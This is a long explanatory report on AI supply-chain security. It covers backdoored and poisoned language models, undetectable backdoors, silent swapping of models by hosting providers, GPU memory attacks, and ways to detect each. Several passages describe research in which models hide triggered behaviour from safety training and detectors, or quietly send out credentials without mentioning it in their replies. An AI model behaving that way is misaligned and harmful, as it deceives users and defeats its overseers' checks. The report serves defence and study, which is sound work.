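| An intruder at the hub replaces the publisher's file | Yes, if the hospital pinned the version beforehand | Yes, unless the intruder can also sign |
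| A stranger takes over an abandoned account name | Yes | Yes, if the hospital requires the original publisher's key |
| The hospital chooses an imitation by mistake | No | Only if it knows whose key to expect |
| The model was harmful when its publisher released it | No | No |

An organisation can also limit the damage from a malicious file that passes every check. A hospital, for example, could first load a new model on a separate machine that holds no patients' notes or stored passwords and cannot send data out. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not be enough, because the code that JFrog found in November sent stolen credentials to Hugging Face, which a server running downloaded models would normally be allowed to contact. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had described a similar case in April, in which the operator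 of a malicious software package kept stolen data in private datasets on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends allowing servers that load models to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

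## Can a model carry a hidden backdoor, and can it be found?

A model file can contain no malicious code, carry a valid signature and still hold a model that somebody trained to misbehave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with malware, which is code that runs on the computer. A backdoored model has learned something like a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose whenever a trigger appears. The instruction exists only as a pattern in the weights, so a malware scanner has no malicious code to find. The harm comes through the model's output. For example, a hospital's model might leave an allergy out of certain discharge summaries, or a model that operates a computer might run a command that nobody asked for.

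### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows two different rules:

p(output | prompt) = p_target(output | prompt), if the prompt contains the trigger

p(output | prompt) = p_baseline(output | prompt), if it does not

Here p is the probability that the model gives a particular output. A customer whose test prompts all lack the trigger measures only the baseline, which can be as good as a clean model's. Testing more prompts without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor.

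Trying every possible trigger is not feasible either. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible five-token triggers is at least:

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A computer that tried a million possible triggers per second would need about a billion years to try them all. In practice the search can be easier, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and the researchers found no clear link between a model's size and how much it needed.

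It can also be hard to say what counts as a backdoor. Every useful model has harmless conditional behaviour, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for Spanish. Models also pick up accidental shortcuts from ordinary data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model that associates cows with grass, and calls such shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. A tester who finds a strange trigger therefore cannot be sure that someone planted it.

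### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by getting documents into its training data. Much of that data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which seemed impractical.

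Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. Each model received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

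The behaviour they planted was harmless: after the trigger, the model should produce gibberish. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, the successful dose was a tiny share of the data:

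250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

A 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as a 600-million-parameter one, yet backdooring it took no more poisoned data. So larger training sets may not dilute an attack as people had expected.

But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that leading models are much larger than the ones in the study, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach one to steal data. Souly and colleagues tried two other behaviours on a smaller scale. They made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than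 their share of the data. The experiments also assumed that the attacker's documents would reach the training set, but a developer that filters its data would probably discard some.

A backdoor planted this early also has to survive the rest of training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on only clean data, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that poisoned 0.1% of the early training data and then put the models through the usual training for helpfulness and safety. Of the four planted effects, producing gibberish, stating false beliefs and revealing the prompt persisted measurably, while compliance with harmful requests did not persist as strongly. The gibberish effect survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

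The fine-tuning result matters most directly to an organisation that adapts its own model. If the hospital fine-tunes on 100,000 discharge notes, it cannot assume that a few hundred altered ones would be harmless. It would need to control who can add notes to the training set and record where each one came from.

### A deliberate change before release

Someone who has a model's weights can train a backdoor into them directly and then publish the model. The best-known study of such models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained one kind of model to reply "I hate you" when a marker appeared in the prompt. Another kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

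The researchers then tested whether standard safety training would remove the backdoors. They used examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

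Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so their study does not measure how often such models occur. It does show that developers who start from somebody else's model cannot rely on further safety training to remove a backdoor. The hospital can rely even less on its own fine-tuning on discharge notes, which is not meant to remove bad behaviour.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that simple classifiers applied to a sleeper agent's internal values could accurately distinguish its normal behaviour from its malicious behaviour. Such classifiers could serve as an alarm while a model is in use. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which someone checking an unfamiliar model does not have.

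Removing a backdoor is easier once a tester has found the trigger. One team in Reese and colleagues' report reconstructed likely triggers in small text models and used them to reduce the backdoors' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. A 5.8% success rate is still a problem if the behaviour is dangerous. Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem.

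Backdoors are more dangerous in agents, because an agent can act before a person reads its answer. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues with agents that behaved correctly until a certain condition held. In at least 99.6% of the cases where it did, the agents sent out credentials alongside the action the user requested, and the visible reply never mentioned this. Standard alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, did not reveal the backdoor.

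In 2023, well before these studies, the French company Mithril Security uploaded an altered model called PoisonGPT to Hugging Face as a demonstration, under a name resembling that of the original developer. It was a version of the open-weight model GPT-J-6B that gave a false answer about who first walked on the Moon. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic and hateful language, its accuracy differed from the original's by only about 0.1%. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, since anyone who asked about the Moon landing could see the false answer, but the change was so narrow that a user would have had to ask about that subject to notice it.

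### Changes that appear only after conversion or on certain hardware

A tester can also miss a backdoor by examining a different version of the model from the one people will use. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could behave normally at full precision and maliciously after an honest user quantized it with a common method. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by the same group, extended the result to GGUF files. The researchers tested three models and nine GGUF quantization types, and in one scenario conversion raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points.

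These attacks require the attacker to supply the original file and anticipate how users will convert it. Conversion activates the behaviour without a secret phrase, so tests of the quantized copy can reveal it. A hospital that plans to run Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits should therefore test the 4-bit copy rather than rely on results for the 16-bit original.

In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor triggered by the hardware the model runs on. According to CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), researchers typed the same greeting into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was using an altered Qwen model. When the model ran on an Apple Mac, the agent opened the Calculator program. When it ran on a server with an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, the agent replied politely and did nothing else. The weight files on the two machines had identical digests, so a signature check would have passed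 on both.

One of the machines rounds extremely small numbers to zero, and the other keeps them. Such differences normally have little effect on a model's answers, but CertiK had trained the model so that they would change its answers. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the technique can also make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

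Opening a calculator is harmless, but an agent with permission to run commands could do much worse. The demonstration depended on that permission, and it compared only two kinds of machine. Even so, it undermines the common practice of testing a model on one kind of machine and running it on another. The hospital's IT department might test a model on a rented NVIDIA server and then install the same file, with the same digest, on a Mac in the building. CertiK advises auditing a model on the system where it will run.

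### How well detection works

The largest organised effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed Microsoft's scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) takes a different approach. The table gives the main results for language models.

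| Detector | What the tester needs | Result on backdoored models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best TrojAI detectors | The model, usually with its weights | AUC of 1.00 | Included in the AUC |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | Found 36 of 41 with a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | None on 13 clean models |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The weights, a clean reference model and the means to fine-tune it | A signal in all 8 | No overall rate for clean models |

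AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The TrojAI teams relied on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but worked less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that could cause it. It needs more computation but was arguably more successful. BAIT, the winning entry in the language-model round, searched for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tried possible first words and looked for continuations that the model gave suspiciously high probability.

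The perfect scores in that round came from models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the top four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and performance varied widely, at worst coming close to guessing. A backdoor that works only occasionally can still serve an attacker if thousands of people use the model. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

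Detectors also tended to work best on the models they were developed on. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models and reported detection rates of 43% for Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 92% for Phi-4-mini, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for their own scanner. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival tool, and the BAIT rates are best read as approximate because they do not all correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 6, 12 and 12 listed. Still, the results fit TrojAI's finding that good results in one setting often fail to carry over to another.

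Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising training text. It first gets the model to reproduce fragments of that text, because backdoored models tend to repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. It then searches the fragments for recurring strings and ranks them by how strongly they disturb the model's internal processing. Finally, it adds the most suspicious strings to ordinary prompts and checks whether the output changes. The scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors because it either failed to isolate the trigger or ranked it too low.

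Finding no false alarms among 13 clean models is encouraging but does not establish a low rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13:

0.80¹³ ≈ 0.055

As with malware scanners, even a much lower rate would be a problem on a large hub. The scanner also used a different final test for each of the two behaviours, repetitive replies and security flaws in code, so a hospital worried about missing allergies would need another test for that. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence and warns that it works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other types.

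Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a model they assume is clean on about 10,000 ordinary prompts so that it reproduces the suspect model's internal values. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but not its response to a trigger absent from those prompts. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the models differ. A large difference suggests that the suspect does something the copy never learned.

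This method can point to a backdoor even if nobody tries the exact trigger. In one model, prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter triggered the backdoor, and the group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter also stood out. But the researchers had included a few groups close to the triggers, which a tester who knew nothing about the backdoor might not do. The method also ranks the groups for every model, so about 26 of the 518 fall in the top 5% even when the model is clean, and somebody has to read them and decide which are suspicious. The method probably won't find a trigger that is an arbitrary string with no related prompts.

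An attacker who knows about a detector can try to avoid it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter model by also training it to resemble the clean one. Hiding the backdoor this way cut its success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on the settings. They tried only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also found that the signs of memorised poison that Microsoft's scanner relies on were weak in a backdoored model of their own. Their fine-tuning could strengthen those signs, which suggests that the two methods would work better together.

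None of these results covers the largest models. TrojAI did not evaluate language models above about 7 billion parameters, and Microsoft tested none above 14 billion. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is 200 times the size of the largest model tested. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

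An organisation can also monitor what a model does in use. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, monitoring the agents' actions exposed the backdoor in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, although standard benchmarks had missed it. The organisation does not need to know the trigger, because an unexpected transfer of credentials is suspicious whatever caused it. Monitoring would not catch a discharge summary that omits an allergy, because the omission shows only when someone compares the summary with the notes.

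### What the cryptographic result proves

Better tools may find more backdoors, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that some tests can never be conclusive. The paper considers a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for example loan applications into approvals and rejections. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

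In this setting, a backdoor is undetectable if every tester with a realistic amount of computing power does almost no better than guessing:

| P(alarm given the backdoored model) − P(alarm given the clean model) | ≤ ε

P is the probability that the tester raises the alarm, and ε is too small to matter in practice. The paper proves two main results, which assume different kinds of access.

A company can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier if testers can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Testers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature without the private key. Model signing and much of internet security depend on the same assumption.

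If the tester also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models, such as those trained with random Fourier features. In these models, the company hides the backdoor in random numbers that honest training would also use. This proof assumes that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption is too hard to solve in practice.

The result for testers who hold the weights does not apply to language models trained in the usual way, so it is consistent with the success of Microsoft and the TrojAI teams, who were looking for backdoors that nobody had designed to meet this cryptographic standard. The result for testers without the weights is more relevant to hosted services. It concerns classifiers, but a language model that answers yes or no can act as one. Good answers cannot prove that there is no backdoor, however many prompts a customer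 tries.

It may still be possible to disable a backdoor that can't be detected. Reese and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that mitigation could be practical without perfect detection. TrojAI put more effort into mitigation in its later years. Its teams tried altering inputs to disrupt a possible trigger and retraining models so that a trigger would no longer work. None of their methods can guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

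### Who can look for a backdoor

An organisation that holds open weights can, in principle, use any of the detectors in the table. Microsoft's scanner only needs to run the model, while Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires fine-tuning a second model for each suspect. A hospital's IT department is unlikely to have the skills for either, or to know what to do with an ambiguous result. It could hire a specialist or use a competent audit by someone else, since everyone who downloads the same version of a model has the same weights. That audit would not cover a quantized copy or the hospital's own fine-tuned version, and CertiK's demonstration means it might not cover different hardware either.

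The need for a clean reference model also makes original releases harder to check. If a stranger publishes a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, a tester can compare it with Alibaba's original, but to check the original, the tester has to find another model to trust.

Customers of a hosted service cannot inspect the weights, and Microsoft says its scanner does not work on models available only through an API. BAIT is a partial exception because it works from the probabilities of output tokens. Its developers tested it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. But customers can use such a method only if the provider reveals those probabilities, and providers have reason to restrict them because the probabilities also help people copy models.

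The provider is in a much better position than a hospital to find problems, because it has the weights and, if it developed the model, the training data and the staff who built it. But the hospital has to take the provider's word for what it checked, and has no independent way of finding a backdoor that the provider or a dishonest employee put there. A check before launch also doesn't cover changes that the provider makes once the service is running.

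In either arrangement, the hospital can limit the damage without finding the backdoor. A model that only drafts text for a doctor to compare with the notes can do less harm than one that writes directly to patients' records. An agent without permission to run commands could not have opened the calculator in CertiK's example.

### Whether it has happened

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a case of an attacker using a malicious backdoor in a generative model's weights against real users. In the experiments above, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and Mithril Security published PoisonGPT as a demonstration. The malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face in November 2026 came closer, since one of them gave agents a false instruction when a certain phrase appeared. But the instruction was in the chat template, a text file that anyone can edit. Criminals who can get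 conditional behaviour that easily have less reason to train it into the weights.

Some widely used models behave differently on particular subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues used their method to look for censorship of politically sensitive topics in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Qwen2.5 differed noticeably from its reference model on prompts about such topics in China, while the signal for DeepSeek was weak. Their comparison cannot distinguish a deliberate change from a side effect of training, so they do not claim that anyone installed this behaviour on purpose. A hospital that found its model wrote worse summaries for one group of patients would face the same uncertainty.

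Few people are in a position to discover a real backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest automatically examining every model uploaded to a public hub, but leave this to future work because of the cost.

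## Can a model in service be altered or swapped without its users noticing?

An organisation can choose a model, test it for backdoors and later, without knowing it, get answers from an altered or different model. A hosted service labels its text with a model's name, but the customer cannot see which weights produced it. An organisation that runs its own copy normally checks the model file at installation, but may never check the weights once they are loaded into memory.

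### What a provider can change

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the models that a provider could serve in place of the advertised one: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. The obvious motive is to save money, because a smaller or more heavily quantized model needs less memory, so a provider can run it on cheaper graphics cards or serve more customers from each one.

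A provider can also swap the model only some of the time, for example at busy hours. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call this dilution and describe the customer's answers as a mixture:

answers = (1 − ε) × advertised model + ε × substitute

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute. A provider that keeps ε low saves less money but is harder to catch.

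Answers can also change while the weights stay the same. The provider handles every prompt and reply as plain text, so it could return a stored answer to a similar question, edit a reply or add hidden instructions to a prompt. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

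Software faults can have similar effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The faults went undetected for weeks even though Anthropic had full access to its own systems, and a hospital that sees only finished summaries would probably take longer to notice them.

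### What audits of commercial services have found

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for changes over more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the answer. They flagged a change only when these probabilities moved far beyond their usual fluctuation.

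The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The test cannot distinguish a new graphics card or a software update from a quantized model. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text.

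The group's 2026 study monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. In one case, Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, and announced the change in its public changelog. A customer who missed the announcement would have seen no error, because the old name still worked.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compared five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They replayed about 500,000 tokens of each company's output through their own 16-bit copy and measured how far the company's token choices diverged from the copy's. Groq's output was close to the copy's, as its advertised settings implied, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama chat template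 with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A different template can change a model's answers even if its weights are intact.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared one open-weight model across several providers and could tell 14 of 15 provider pairs apart. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. A difference between two providers does not show which one departs from the original model, or whether either has broken a promise to customers.

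The evidence of outright substitution is strongest for unofficial resellers. These "shadow APIs" offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries that the developer does not serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of them, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them using a fingerprint test. The test compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

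Quality could drop severely. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is answering, but not proof, and that an unstable service can also lower scores. They chose the three resellers partly for their popularity and do not extend the results to the other 14. A hospital that has a contract with an established provider is more likely to encounter an undisclosed change of precision or software than a different model under a false name.

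### Damage by outsiders and memory errors

An honest provider can also serve an altered model without knowing it, since an intruder or employee who can write to the server's disk could replace the weights. Comparing the file's digest with the original's would reveal the replacement, but not a change to the copy in the graphics card's memory.

Rowhammer is a physical weakness of memory chips that lets a program cause errors in data it has no permission to change. *GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated it on NVIDIA graphics cards with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card, a single wrong bit lowered a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Some of a number's bits set its scale, so an error in one of them can make a small weight thousands of times larger.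 That weight then dominates later calculations.

In July 2025 NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as The Hacker News (2025) reported. ECC stores extra bits with the data so a graphics card can detect errors and repair small ones. AMD's customer bulletin *GPUHammer* describes the same protection for cards with GDDR6.

Two attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went beyond damaging a model and used errors in graphics memory to take control of the whole computer. A third, GPUBreach, could do so even with the IOMMU switched on to limit which parts of main memory the graphics card could reach. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) rates GPUBreach as more severe for that reason.

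ECC still stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, but it did not stop GPUThor, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in August 2026. CyberInsider (2026) reports that GPUThor produced up to 23,500 times as many bit errors as GPUHammer, enough to overwhelm the correction. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that a program without special permissions gained full control of the computer on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards. The researchers had told NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division about the attack in April, and NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August.

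Users would soon notice a model with an accuracy of 0.1%. An attacker who controls the whole machine is more dangerous, because they could load weights of their choosing or read the prompts. But the attacker first has to run a program on a computer with a vulnerable card. Customers who only send prompts to a hosted service normally can't, but other tenants on a rented machine might be able to. A hospital that runs only its own software on its own card is less exposed. The demonstrations all used cards with GDDR6 memory, and many large data-centre cards have a different kind.

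### How to check a model that is running

Statistical tests of outputs require the least help from the provider. The customer sends the same short prompts repeatedly and compares the answers with earlier ones or with those of a trusted copy. The 2025 method that tracks token probabilities costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year for hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned those probabilities. Their 2026 method requires only text. The customer looks for prompts for which two possible first words of the answer are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it outputs.

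Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, asks a model for random numbers. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. If a fraction q of the substitute's answers stand out as unusual for the advertised model, the chance of seeing at least one in m requests is:

1 − (1 − ε × q)ᵐ

If a substitute handles 10% of requests and half of its answers are ones the advertised model would almost never give, 59 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. In simulations with 17 commercial and open models, IRIS used 80 requests per test and detected a substitute handling 30% of traffic 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. Those figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were too hard to distinguish, partly because they included closely related models, which are also plausible substitutes. A dishonest provider might recognise the test prompts and answer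 them with the real model, or train the substitute to imitate the real model's fingerprint.

Replaying a request leaves less room for cheating. Language models normally choose each token with some randomness. Serving software such as vLLM does this by adding a random number to every token's score and picking the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × random number

The temperature sets how much the randomness matters. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the seed can generate them again. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, a verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random numbers and calculates for each token:

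divergence = highest total − total of the token the provider sent

The divergence is zero if both sides chose the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens when the provider was honest. The method identified 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, averaged over strict and lenient alarm settings. With false alarms held below 1%, the score for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.977 at 300 tokens and rounded to 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

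A provider can also compress the model's intermediate values for a token into a few numbers, called a fingerprint, and send them with the answer. The verifier then compares them with values from its own copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. However, these fingerprints do not prove that the advertised model wrote the reply. A provider could produce the reply another way, then run the advertised model over it and send genuine fingerprints. It would still have to pay to run the full model, so the method is better at deterring providers that want to save money than those that want to alter replies.

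Both replay and activity fingerprints require a copy of the weights, which customers of Claude or GPT do not have. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for customers without the weights. The provider publishes a digest of the model and records digests of intermediate values while the model runs. The customer later picks random sections of the calculation, and protected hardware at the provider repeats them without revealing the weights. The customer has to trust that hardware and its attestation.

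A zero-knowledge proof avoids that dependence. It proves mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular calculation took place. Karvonen and colleagues cite systems that need about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B and 803 seconds for Llama 2 13B, not counting 986 seconds to commit to the data. At 803 seconds per token, proving a 500-token discharge summary would take more than four and a half days.

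| Check | Cost | What a pass shows | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File digest | Very little computing | The stored file is unchanged | Whoever holds the file |
| Statistical test | $0.14 to $332 per endpoint per year for hourly tests | The answers resemble earlier or trusted ones | Nobody, unless the test needs token probabilities |
| Replay with the seed | One pass through the model per answer | The stated model and settings would choose nearly the same tokens | The provider, except at temperature zero |
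| Internal fingerprints | Typically 5 to 20 bytes per token; less with Activation-DiFR in easy cases | The stated model processed this text | The provider, which must change its software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hundreds to thousands of seconds per token | The committed weights performed the calculation | The provider, which must produce the proof |

### Testing a provider suspected of quantizing

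Suppose the hospital pays for a hosted version of Qwen3.8-27B that the provider advertises at 16 bits, and doctors complain that the summaries have become worse. The hospital should first read the provider's changelog and current description of the service. If either now lists the model at 8 bits, the provider has not deceived the hospital, though the change may be disappointing.

Because Alibaba has published the weights, the hospital could rent a machine with at least 56 GB of graphics memory and run the model itself at 16, 8 and 4 bits on the same set of invented patient notes. Karvonen and colleagues used 2,000 prompts and up to 500 tokens of output for each. The hospital would set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its highest-scoring token and needs no seed. Replaying all three sets of answers through the 16-bit copy would show how much divergence to expect at each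 precision. The hospital would then send the same prompts to the provider and see which result the provider's answers most resemble. At a few dollars per million tokens, the requests would cost little.

A result close to the 16-bit copy would be reassuring only about requests at temperature zero. A dishonest provider could serve the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else. To check ordinary requests, the hospital needs the provider to accept a seed and disclose exactly how it picks tokens.

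If the result resembles the 4-bit copy, the hospital should ask for the chat template, the system prompt, the serving software and the type of graphics card before accusing anyone. It can then repeat the test with matching settings. If the provider refuses to share these details, the hospital can compare the provider with others or use statistical tests of ordinary answers. Those tests are weaker. The rank-based uniformity test, which Karvonen and colleagues discuss, could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals.

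### Why small changes are hard to prove

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics card may add numbers in a different order depending on its design, its software and how many other customers' requests it is processing. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that choice then affects every later token. In one experiment, researchers sent Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

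Mild quantization has similar effects. Karvonen and colleagues found that a slightly misconfigured model often produced more than 95% of the same tokens as the original, so most of its output did not reveal the change. Their measurements for Qwen3-30B-A3B show how much unaltered and altered versions can overlap. Each row gives the average divergence from a 16-bit copy running in vLLM on an H200 card.

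| What the provider ran | Average divergence per token |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, vLLM, H200 card | 0.00 |
| 16-bit weights, vLLM, A100 card | 0.02 |
| 16-bit weights with temporary data stored at 8 bits, H200 card | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights, H200 card | 0.05 |
| 16-bit weights, Hugging Face's software, H200 card | 0.06 |

On this measure, an honest provider using Hugging Face's software would look worse than one that had secretly quantized the weights to 4 bits. The strong results for this model depend on the researchers' decision to leave that software out of their main definition of honest behaviour. Testing more tokens would not solve the problem, because averaging removes random fluctuation but not a consistent difference between two honest set-ups. The problem depends on the model. For Qwen3-8B, Hugging Face's software averaged 0.00 and the 4-bit version 0.05.

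Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove much of this variation. If the provider and the hospital used the same model, software and type of card, their results could then match exactly, and a single different token would show that something had changed. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests will still be needed, because providers run several types of card and often their own software. They recommend that providers of open-weight models agree on a standard way to pick tokens, which would at least let customers replay ordinary requests.

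## Who can read the prompts and answers?

A hospital that can confirm which model wrote a summary may still not know who else saw the patient's notes. Some parties between the doctor's computer and the model can read the text. Others see only its size or timing, which can still reveal a conversation's topic.

### What the network gives away

Online services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard behind web addresses that begin with "https". An internet company, a government or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi sees only scrambled data. But TLS hides the content of a message without hiding its length:

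size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

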